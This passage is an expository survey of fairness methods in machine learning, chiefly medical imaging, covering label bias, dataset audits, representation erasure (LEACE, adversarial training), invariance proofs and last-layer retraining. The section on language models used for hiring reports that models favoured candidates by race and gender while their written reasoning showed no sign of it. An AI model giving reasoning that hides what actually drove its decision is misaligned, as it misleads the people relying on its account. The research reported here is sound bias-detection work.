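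It is hard to tell how much of a remaining gap is noise. One method put the lowest achievable error in the census data at 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women, but another gave ranges for men and women that overlapped almost completely. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that researchers usually don't have the best possible classifier to compare with, so they often can't estimate noise or bias directly. A fitted curve doesn't isolate noise either, because its limit δ also includes any bias that more data does not remove.

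### Wrong labels in both training and test data

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis. Suppose now that every case of the illness shows on an X-ray, but doctors record half of group 2's ill patients as healthy. The group's recorded base rate is then 15 per cent instead of 30.

If the doctors' mistakes follow a pattern visible in the images, a network can learn to reproduce the records exactly. The table shows its results for group 2.

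| | Compared with the records | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients detected | 30 of 30 | 30 of 60 |
| Well patients flagged | 0 of 170 | 0 of 140 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 85% |

On a test set from the same source, this network scores perfectly for both groups and satisfies equalized odds. A better network that found all 60 ill patients would appear to raise 30 false alarms, so a developer who relied on the test would choose the worse network.

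If the doctors' mistakes are random, no network can reproduce them. A network that flags all 60 ill patients in group 2 and a network that flags nobody in the group each agree with 85 per cent of the group's records. The 15 per cent disagreement looks like noise, which could lead the developer to pay for a blood test when the hospital needs to correct its labels. More patients from the same hospital would not help, because doctors would mislabel them at the same rate. A network that cannot tell the groups apart has some protection, since 110 of the 140 patients with visible signs are correctly labelled "ill".

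Researchers can measure the effect of flawed labels when they also have better labels for the same images. Several such studies concern segmentation, in which a network outlines a tumour or an organ instead of giving a diagnosis. The score measures how much the network's outline overlaps with a reference outline.

In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast MRI scans with one tumour outline drawn by experts and another by software. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied scans of the neck. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately shrank the outlines of some women's faces and left the men's unchanged.

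| Images and groups | Gap measured with flawed labels | Gap measured with better labels |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours, youngest and oldest patients | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Neck scans, best-served and worst-served age groups | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Faces, half of the women's outlines altered | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Faces, three-quarters of the women's outlines altered | 10.0 | 17.0 |

Flawed labels can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. In the face experiment, the measured gap shrank while the true gap tripled, so a developer could have believed the gap was closing.

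The neck scans also show how misleading statistical significance can be. The flawed outlines came from another network trained on the same expert outlines, so it and the tested network made similar mistakes. Within each age group, the tested network's scores varied only about a quarter as much against the flawed outlines as against the expert ones. None of 63 comparisons between groups was significant with the expert outlines, but 11 were with the flawed ones, even though the age gap was much smaller.

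In the breast MRI study, training on the software's outlines widened the true gap from 4.0 to 6.6 points. Giving each age group the same numbers of easy and hard cases left the 4.0-point gap almost unchanged, at 3.6. With 349 patients in each group, these gaps have standard errors of roughly 1.6 points, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

Flawed labels can also make a gap appear where none exists. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) found that speech recognition systems in India seemed to perform differently for urban and rural speakers. The difference disappeared after the test transcripts were carefully corrected.

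### Different causes behind the same records

Suppose all 80 ill patients in group 1 have a shadow on their X-rays, and no healthy patient in that group does. In group 2, 60 patients have the shadow, and the hospital recorded 30 of them as ill and 30 as healthy. Doctors may have missed the illness in the 30 recorded as healthy. Or those patients may be healthy, with shadows left by an old infection that was common in group 2.

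The records are identical in both cases, but the correct risk for a patient in group 2 with a shadow is 100 per cent in the first and 50 per cent in the second. The hospital needs to correct its labels in the first case, whereas in the second the labels are right and it needs a test that distinguishes old scars from disease. If it bought that test in the first case but kept the old labels, a network could still learn to repeat the doctors' mistakes.

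*No Fair Lunch* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) classifies such problems by their causes. It defines a dataset as unbiased if, once the signs of disease are known, traits that reveal a patient's group give no further information about the label. A dataset can fail to meet this definition because group membership is linked to having the disease (prevalence), to how the disease looks (presentation) or to how doctors label it (annotation). Each kind of difference can be legitimate or unfair.

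| Difference | Legitimate example | Unfair example | Remedy for the unfair case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to skin clinics | Collect more data, resample it, or remove group information from the representation |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in women and men | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease | Collect better data; no general method is known |
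| Annotation | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software labels reports less accurately in one language | Relabel everyone by the same standard |

According to the paper, ordinary training is probably appropriate in the legitimate cases, and a developer might even give the network the patient's group as an input. But the two examples in each pair can produce the same data. For instance, equalising the base rates is a correction if group 2's higher rate exists only at this hospital, but an error if the difference is biological.

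The paper's rule of thumb is to ask whether the difference would still exist in an unbiased setting where the model might be used. Answering that takes medical knowledge and sometimes an ethical judgement. According to the paper, a dataset can contain both fair and unfair differences, and no known image-analysis method handles the two together.

### Small and unrecorded groups

Even with correct labels, a dataset may have too few people in a group to measure the group's error rate. Five attributes with four values each define 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 records average fewer than ten people per combination. If a tenth of the people are ill, each combination has about one ill patient on average. Even with ten ill patients, a measured detection rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Getting 100 ill patients in every combination would take more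 than a million records, even if people were spread evenly.

Checking one attribute at a time requires far fewer people but can miss a problem completely. Suppose a network detects 90 per cent of cases of an illness in young women and old men, but only 70 per cent in old women and young men. If the four groups have equal numbers of ill patients, the detection rate is 80 per cent for women, men, young people and old people alike.

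*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit that shows why combinations of attributes matter. Of two models for identifying patients who might benefit from planning their future care, one tended to miss more Hispanic or Latino men whose race was listed as "Other". Such findings are often uncertain. In the neck-scan study, only about 20 of the 76 test scans with expert labels came from Black patients, and the smaller racial groups had too few patients for formal tests even in the full dataset.

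Some important groups may not appear in the records. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* points out that two groups can have equal numbers of patients labelled "ill" but differ in how severe their disease is. If nobody recorded severity, a developer can't balance it across the groups or compare error rates by severity.

Chen and colleagues looked for hidden groups by sorting patients by the content of their clinical notes. They used notes from 25,879 intensive care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups. Sorting patients this way can suggest where to collect more data or measure something new, but it can only find differences that show up in the notes.

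### What dataset audits can detect

An audit can look for likely shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for this from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT measures each recorded attribute's utility (how much it helps predict the label) and detectability (how well a network can recognise it in the input). An attribute with both properties is a possible shortcut.

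Utility is based on mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the attribute A:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H measures uncertainty in bits. To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the input and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. Each prediction comes from a network that did not train on that record. If the disease causes the visible signs, they train separate networks for patients with and without the disease, so a network cannot predict the attribute just by recognising the disease.

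They tested G-AUDIT on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign. The scores below are adjusted for chance.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

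The year and the image dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic produced a photograph. Networks could still recognise both the year and the original dimensions after the researchers had resized every image to the same size. An audit limited to demographic attributes would have missed the most likely shortcuts.

To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily detected artificial mark that was about as useful as these attributes. When they reversed its relation to the disease in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly a worst case, because a real camera clue is harder to detect and is unlikely to reverse completely at a new hospital.

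Attributes that do not describe patients can still affect groups differently. In an audit of medical notes for stigmatising language, clinical specialty was more useful than race or sex for two of the three tasks. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could treat these groups differently without recognising sex or race directly.

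G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes. In the skin-lesion test, Drenkow and colleagues excluded images with any missing attribute, and in a test on intensive care records they merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 people. These steps make the calculations more reliable but can remove small groups from the audit. The tool also can't determine whether an attribute is a legitimate risk factor, so the researchers leave that decision to medical experts.

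The audit also assumes the recorded labels are correct. In the example hospital, a patient's group provides 0.033 bits of information about illness when the labels are accurate. If doctors record half of group 2's ill patients as healthy, it provides only 0.003 bits about the recorded labels. The mislabelling makes the groups' recorded illness rates more similar, so the dataset looks less risky.

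Other audits search for wrong labels directly. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* adapts confident learning, which trains networks on part of the data and flags labels in the rest that contradict the networks' confident predictions. When the researchers altered half of the women's face outlines, the share of flagged pixels rose from 3.1 to 15.0 per cent for women and stayed near 3 per cent for men. The signal weakened when they altered all the women's outlines, because the networks had learned to reproduce the altered style.

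Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, estimate how much each training example contributes to a network's mistakes on test data. When they relabelled a fifth of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s, their method flagged almost 90 per cent of the wrong labels and only 0.4 per cent of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, wrongly labelled examples also tended to have higher estimated contributions. But the method depends on test labels that don't share the training labels' errors, because otherwise a network that reproduces those errors is scored as correct.

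A more direct check is to have experts re-examine a random sample. In the example hospital, 30 of the 170 patients in group 2 who are recorded as healthy are actually ill. Experts who reviewed 50 of those 170 would find about nine ill patients, but they would find none among 50 patients recorded as healthy in group 1. This works only if the reviewers can recognise what the first doctors missed, which may require a biopsy or later medical records as well as a second look at the X-ray.

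## Removing group information from the representation

A developer who can neither balance nor relabel the data can still try to change what information the network keeps from it. Fair representation learning aims to remove information about the group from the representation Z, so that the last layer cannot use it to treat groups unequally.

### Methods of removal

Adversarial training, which DANN uses, trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the group from Z. In each training step, the feature extractor g adjusts its settings to reduce

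L_disease − κ L_group

where L_group is the adversary's loss and κ sets how much removal counts compared with diagnosis. The minus sign rewards g for features that make the adversary fail. Brown and colleagues weakened their networks' encoding of age in a similar way. Even if the adversary ends up guessing, a stronger classifier may still find the group, so researchers check the result with new probes.

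Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a penalty on the distance between the groups' representations. The simplest penalty compares only their averages. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions, using a similarity k that is close to 1 for two nearby representations and close to 0 for two distant ones:

MMD² = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 2) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

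The penalty is zero when both groups are spread over the same regions in the same proportions. According to *Drop the shortcuts*, a weakness of such penalties is that the distance estimates are unstable when the groups differ in size.

Linear erasure works on a network that has already finished training. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *LEACE* (2023). Let μ be the average representation, Σ the table of covariances between its entries, and c the list of covariances between each entry and group membership. For two groups, LEACE replaces each representation z with

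z′ = z − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The fraction measures how far the patient lies along the direction that best separates the groups. Subtracting that fraction of c gives both groups the same average representation while changing the representations as little as possible. A linear probe can then predict the group no better than a constant guess. This guarantee covers only linear probes and only the data used to fit the formula, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

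Image augmentation disguises group traits before the network receives the image. *Drop the shortcuts* rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40 per cent of their size and bent them with a fisheye effect, all at random. The aim was to make race or age about as hard to recognise as the disease, so that neither would be an easy shortcut. The method requires no record of anyone's group. It also works without retraining, by averaging a trained network's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each new image.

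### Two kinds of invariance

Complete removal can mean two things. Marginal invariance means that the representation Z has the same distribution in every group, and class-conditional invariance means that this holds among people with the same true label. Parikh and colleagues show that each guarantees a different measure of fairness.

Let S be the set of representations for which the last layer gives a score of at least τ. The model flags a patient exactly when Z falls in S, so

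P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z in S | A = a)

Under marginal invariance, the right-hand side is the same for every group. The left-hand side must be too, which is demographic parity. Restricting the same equation to patients with label y gives

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z in S | Y = y, A = a)

Under class-conditional invariance, the rate of positive predictions among people with label y is the same for every group. True-positive rates (y = 1) and false-positive rates (y = 0) are therefore equal across groups, which is equalized odds. Both proofs assume that the model applies the same last layer and threshold to everyone. Neither converse holds, since a model can satisfy either measure at one threshold even if Z differs between groups.

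When base rates differ, the two goals conflict. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds, flagging a share t of ill patients and a share f of well patients in each group. The shares of the two groups that it flags then differ by

(t − f)(π₂ − π₁)

where π₁ and π₂ are the base rates. This formula gives the 14-point gap of the detector in the first section. Demographic parity requires the difference to be zero. With unequal base rates, that happens only if t = f, which means that the model flags ill and well patients equally often and is useless.

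Unlike marginal invariance, class-conditional invariance also holds when base rates change, because the ill and well patients in each group look the same as before and only their proportions change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The marginal method's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the class-conditional method's equalized-odds gap stayed low, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

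### The cost of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the least that demographic parity can cost. If a model flags a share q of a group whose base rate is π, its error rate e in that group is at least |q − π|. If it flags more people than are ill, the surplus must be false alarms, and if it flags fewer, the shortfall must be missed cases. Parity requires the same q in both groups, so

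e₁ + e₂ ≥ |q − π₁| + |q − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

In the hospital with base rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.20. The table gives the best possible results for three values of q.

| Share flagged in each group | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 2 | Sum of error rates | Errors among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 0.20 | 40 |
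| 20% | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 30% | 160 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 0.20 | 160 |

Flagging 10 per cent of each group can classify every patient in group 1 correctly. But it allows only 20 flags in group 2, which has 60 ill patients, so the model finds at most a third of them. This flagging rate also gives the fewest errors overall under parity, because group 1 has four times as many patients. A developer who imposes parity and otherwise minimises the average error will therefore tend to produce a model whose errors all fall on the smaller group.

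The bound applies to any model with demographic parity, however the developer achieved it. If the groups' flagging rates differ a little, the bound falls by that difference. Parikh and colleagues checked it against 2,040 evaluations of their models, and none fell below it.

### Conflicts with calibration and severity

Both kinds of invariance are hard to reconcile with calibration by group. If scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score equals its base rate, which is 0.10 in group 1 and 0.30 in group 2. Marginal invariance gives both groups the same average score, so the scores must be miscalibrated for at least one group.

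Class-conditional invariance conflicts with calibration for a different reason. A representation that records only the faint shadow from the hospital example satisfies class-conditional invariance, but the correct risk for a patient with the shadow is 31 per cent in group 1 and 63 per cent in group 2. The last layer can't give both scores, because it receives the same Z for these patients in both groups. A perfect detector avoids the conflict, since its scores are all 0 or 1. Parikh and colleagues also note that calibrated scores can still have equal error rates at one chosen threshold, which is a weaker requirement than class-conditional invariance.

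Differences in severity cause a further problem. Suppose again that 20 per cent of ill patients in group 1 and 60 per cent of those in group 2 have severe disease. A representation that records severity accurately will then have different distributions for the ill patients in each group. To make the distributions equal without changing group 1's, a network would have to represent two-thirds of group 2's severe cases as mild. The same z would then mean different things in the two groups, and a doctor who used it to decide whom to treat first would give some severely ill patients in group 2 too low a priority.

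### What happened when researchers enforced invariance

Parikh and colleagues (September 2026) tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert. To widen the difference in base rates, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer, in both the training and test data. In the Dutch census data, where the task was to predict who had a high-level occupation, this left base rates of 20 per cent for women and 62 per cent for men.

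They enforced invariance by using normalising flows, which are reversible transformations, to reshape the groups' representations until they overlapped. The table gives average results from three training runs at the strongest setting.

| Data | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, marginal | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary training | Equalized-odds gap, marginal | Equalized-odds gap, class-conditional |
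|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Adult (US incomes) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

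Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap on every dataset, as expected from the proof. It also widened the equalized-odds gap on four of the five tabular datasets. On the Dutch data, error rates for women and men had been similar and became very unequal. The AUROC on the tabular data fell by 0.07 to 0.19. Parikh and colleagues also tried making only the final score independent of sex on the Dutch data. This gave much the same fairness results with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, so removing group information from all of Z reduced accuracy more than parity required.

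Marginal invariance narrowed the equalized-odds gap on COMPAS and the X-rays. In all three cases it removed only part of the group information, and probes could still predict the group with AUROCs of 0.56 on COMPAS and 0.62 and 0.64 on the X-rays. The X-ray networks had also started with far more information about sex than the diagnosis required, so the method could remove much of it before losing anything useful for the diagnosis. Their equalized-odds gaps fell to 0.02 and 0.01 at a medium setting but rose to 0.05 at the strongest, which suggests that removing too much can undo the benefit of moderate removal.

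Class-conditional invariance narrowed the equalized-odds gap in every case except Communities & Crime, where the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. That test set contains only 400 communities, and the gap had a standard deviation of 0.16 across training runs. AUROC fell by at most 0.03 on any dataset. Calibration got worse on the X-rays, where the distance between the average score and the true rate differed between the sexes by 5 to 7 percentage points, up from about 1.

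Some of these results are less secure than the averages suggest. In an appendix table of individual runs, the class-conditional gaps on the Adult data are 0.41 to 0.48 instead of 0.08. Probes could still predict sex well among people with the same label in those runs, so the method had evidently not achieved invariance. The results also depend on the threshold. The marginal method's gap on the Adult data was 0.40 with a threshold tuned on validation data, but 0.06 with a threshold of 0.5, because at 0.5 the model made very few positive predictions for anyone.

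### Methods that leave the group recognisable

Parikh and colleagues had first tried adversarial training on the X-rays. The networks' equalized-odds gaps were small, at 0.03 and 0.04, but probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. A smaller gap therefore does not prove that a method has removed group information. It may be a side effect of the extra loss term, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the reported successes of removal methods.

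They then compared many methods on detecting fluid in the lungs, this time with the natural base rates. Each range covers the settings they tried.

| Method | AUROC for the diagnosis | Best probe's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| LEACE | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Normalising flow | 0.77–0.84 | 0.56–0.85 |
| Several adversaries at once | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52–0.77 |
| Distribution matching with MMD | 0.80–0.82 | 0.51–0.65 |
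| Obliviator, a nonlinear erasure method | 0.75–0.76 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Same score for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After LEACE, linear probes could no longer recover group information, but nonlinear probes recovered it as well as before. The methods that came closest to removing it completely also lost the most diagnostic accuracy. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Parikh and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish general limits of any method.

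### Removal that makes the group easier to recognise

On the Dutch data, marginal invariance reduced the best probe's AUROC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52, which is close to chance. But among people with the same occupation label, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79. On the credit-card data it rose from 0.62 to 0.69.

The hospital example shows how this can happen. The perfect detector's representation is 1 for ill patients and 0 for well ones, so its average is 0.10 in group 1, 0.30 in group 2 and 0.14 overall. *LEACE* includes a variant that moves every group's average to the overall average when each patient's group is known. Here, it adds 0.04 to the representation of everyone in group 1 and subtracts 0.16 from that of everyone in group 2.

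| | Ill | Well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Group 2 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.14 |

The group averages now match, so a linear probe cannot recover the group. But each of the four kinds of patient has a different value, so anyone who knows these values can identify a patient's group with certainty. Before the change, the representation contained no information about the group beyond what could be inferred from the diagnosis.

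He and colleagues prove that linear erasure always faces this choice when group and label are associated. Let m₁ be the average representation of ill patients and m₀ that of well ones, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. The groups' overall averages then differ by

(π₂ − π₁)(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes the average representation the same in every group. If the disease is more common in one group than another, this has one of two consequences. Either patients with and without the disease also have the same average representation, so a linear classifier can no longer detect the disease, or the groups' averages differ among patients with the same diagnosis.

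In tests on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, He and colleagues could still recover the erased attribute among faces with the same label, with all four image encoders they tried. They also tested chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it, as the attribute to erase. After LEACE, a classifier trained to find the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so an auditor could wrongly take the classifier's poor performance as proof that the erasure worked. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the groups' averages within each label. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, and the tube remained about as detectable within each diagnosis.

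### Parity through awareness of the group

A developer can also penalise unequal predictions directly, without constraining the representation itself. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, studied networks trained with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average scores. They took nine attributes of the faces in CelebA, such as "smiling" and "young", and used one as the label and another as the group, which gave 72 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained networks with 12 strengths of the penalty and then fitted a linear probe to predict the group.

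A stronger penalty was associated with a more accurate probe in 71 of the 72 cases, and the relation was statistically significant in 62. When the label was "attractive" and the group was sex, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 per cent, because the networks had made their predictions more equal by getting better at distinguishing women from men.

The hospital example suggests why. To flag 10 per cent of each group while making the fewest errors, a network must flag every ill patient in group 1 but only the highest-scoring third of group 2's ill patients. This requires a stricter threshold for group 2, which the network can apply only if it recognises the patient's group.

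Lohaus and colleagues tested this by training a network with two outputs, f for the label and g for the group, and combining them:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

With suitable constants, F reproduced the decisions of a penalised network about as well as a second penalised network did when trained from another random start. For the networks closest to parity, replacing each person's group output with a typical value for the other sex changed up to 30 per cent of the decisions about who was "attractive", compared with about 7 per cent from retraining alone. Few decisions changed when the penalty had made only a small difference to parity, as with "smiling".

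Lohaus and colleagues argue that such networks may be unlawful in the United States, where employers may not use different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, even to correct a disadvantage. They tested penalties on predictions and a method that changes training labels, but not methods that remove the group from Z. They don't expect the same result in the last layer of networks trained with those removal methods, though earlier layers might still encode the group.

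### When removal can improve accuracy

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, Glocker and others) defines two properties a developer would want from a removal method. The method is effective if it removes group information that an ordinary network would have encoded, and harmless if the representation Z still predicts the test labels as well as the whole image does. The paper proves that no method can be both if the training and test patients come from the same population.

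The proof assumes that an ordinary network keeps exactly the information that helps it predict the training labels. Under this assumption, the network encodes group traits only if they help, so there is nothing to remove if they don't. Traits that help in training help just as much in test patients from the same population, so removing them makes predictions worse.

Real networks don't meet this assumption, since they also keep group information that doesn't help with the task. Removing it could be harmless, as it nearly was in Parikh and colleagues' class-conditional X-ray networks, and could even improve accuracy by reducing overfitting. But the proof does show that removal can't add information, so a developer who expects it to improve predictions in the same population is relying on a side effect like this.

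The experiments covered 660 training runs on chest X-rays and photographs of skin and eyes. The researchers first trained and tested on unaltered data, where an adversarial method did no better than ordinary training. They then altered one group's training data by removing cases, degrading images or changing labels, and again tested on unaltered data.

The adversarial method helped the altered group only when its images had been degraded and the two groups were easy to tell apart. It brought little benefit when cases were missing or labels were wrong. The result for wrong labels is surprising, because a network that can't separate the groups should be partly protected from label errors confined to one of them. Perhaps the method did not remove enough group information.

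Removing group information substantially reduced accuracy for both groups when they were hard to tell apart. The researchers suggest that weak group traits are more closely mixed with the signs of disease, so removing the traits also removes information about the disease. The value of removal depends on how the data is biased, but developers are most tempted to use it when nobody knows what the bias is.

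Removal also breaks down when the group almost determines the label in the training data. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A)

Here I(Z; Y) is the information in bits that Z carries about the label, I(Z; A) is the information it carries about the group, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the label left once the group is known. In the hospital, H(Y | A) is 0.55 bits and the total uncertainty about the diagnosis is 0.58 bits. Removing all group information would therefore still allow a very good detector. If every woman in a dataset were blond and no man were, H(Y | A) would be zero, and a representation with no information about sex could carry none about hair colour.

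Li and colleagues created this situation by deleting all blond men and all non-blonde women from CelebA's training set. On a balanced set of faces, six removal methods were right 63 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for ordinary training. On the kinds of people missing from the training data, all were right only about a third of the time, worse than guessing. On coloured digits, the same kinds of method had a clear advantage when colour was a moderately good clue to the digit, but lost it as the clue became nearly perfect. Earlier studies had reported results only for the moderate range.

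### Evidence in favour of removal

Yang and colleagues' results at new hospitals still support weaker encoding of group information, but weaker encoding can't fully explain the results of image augmentation. In *Drop the shortcuts*, distorting the X-rays lowered the AUROC of networks trained to recognise Black patients from 0.95 to 0.83. The AUROC for recognising sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986, yet the gap in error rates between the sexes shrank proportionally more than the gap between races.

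The improvements on X-rays were also small in absolute terms. Averaged over ten findings, the gap fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points between racial groups, from 2.7 to 2.1 between the sexes and from 20.8 to 17.9 between age groups. The 95 per cent interval for the racial gap ran from 1.0 to 10.0 points before augmentation and from 0.7 to 9.7 after, so it is unclear whether augmentation narrowed that gap. On brain scans, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.86 to 0.56, and the gap between women and men in errors about Alzheimer's disease fell from 26 to 18 points, but that dataset had only 272 patients.

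#### Language models used for hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the clearest example of successful removal. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés, changing only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked them whom to interview. With a short job description and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the prompt also included a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

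Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal representations of open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. At each layer, they took the difference between two groups' average representations, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. When a model read a résumé, they replaced each representation v with

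v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

Every candidate then has the same position b along u, halfway between the groups. An earlier version of the method set this position to zero, but that left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give a valid answer.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so they were not fitted to these résumés. The edit also reduced the bias when the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of a college such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. Removing names from applications would not have prevented this bias. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, scores fell by less than 0.5 per cent for Gemma-2 and the Mistral model and by 1 to 3.7 per cent for Gemma-3.

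Removing group information was easier here than in the hospital. Each comparison used two versions of the same résumé, so the right decision was the same for both and there was no difference in base rates to preserve. In that case, neither the bound on error rates nor the proof about identical populations implies any loss of accuracy. Karvonen and Marks also measured the models' decisions, so traces of race that a nonlinear probe might find matter less than they would if the goal were privacy. They did not test whether the edited models chose the candidates who would do the job best.

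## Retraining on balanced data, reweighting the loss and choosing thresholds

A developer can also keep the representation Z, including its group information, and retrain only the last layer on balanced data. Two papers seem to disagree about whether this works. *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?* (Dullerud, Roth and colleagues, 2022) found that gaps learned in a frozen representation persisted after the last layer was retrained on balanced data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that retraining the last layer worked about as well as the best methods that train the whole network.

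Dullerud and colleagues studied embeddings, which are reusable representations trained to place similar images close together. Starting with a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, they removed 90 per cent of the training images of 50 randomly chosen species and added images of the other species to keep the total the same. They trained an embedding on this set, froze it, and then trained simple classifiers on the original, balanced photographs. The accuracy gap between the 50 species and the rest was 13.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when the embedding had also been trained on balanced data. With a different loss function, the gaps were 17.9 and 1.6 points.

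Kirichenko and colleagues trained ordinary networks on data in which a shortcut predicted the label, such as the background in Waterbirds or sex in CelebA. They then replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each cell (combination of label and shortcut). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
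| Worst cell, ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Worst cell, last layer retrained | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Average, ordinary training | 98.1 | 95.3 | 82.8 | 92.1 |
| Average, last layer retrained | 94.2 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 87.2 |

The two studies froze similar parts of a network but started from different problems.

| | Dullerud and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
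| Frozen part | An embedding meant for later tasks | Every layer but the last of a network trained for the same task |
| Problem in the original data | Very few images of some species | A shortcut linked to the label |
| Balanced for retraining | Images per species | Examples per cell |
| Measure | Accuracy gap between rare and common species | Accuracy in the worst cell |

The bird collection has about 60 photographs of each species, half of them for training, so the embedding was trained on only about three of each rare species. It probably never learned features for the markings that distinguish these species, and a new last layer can't use features that Z lacks. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the network was trained on more than 1,100 water birds and 3,600 land birds. Only certain combinations of bird and background were rare, so the network could learn what the birds look like and still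 give the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. Without retraining, accuracy in the worse class was 93.7 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent in the worst cell on the original pictures. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background reached 94 per cent on grey. These networks had been pretrained on another image collection, but the researchers found similar results without pretraining. When they joined a simple image to a harder one, as Shah and colleagues had done, a new last layer could usually recover the harder feature. It failed when the simple image predicted the label perfectly and the harder task was to tell cars from trucks.

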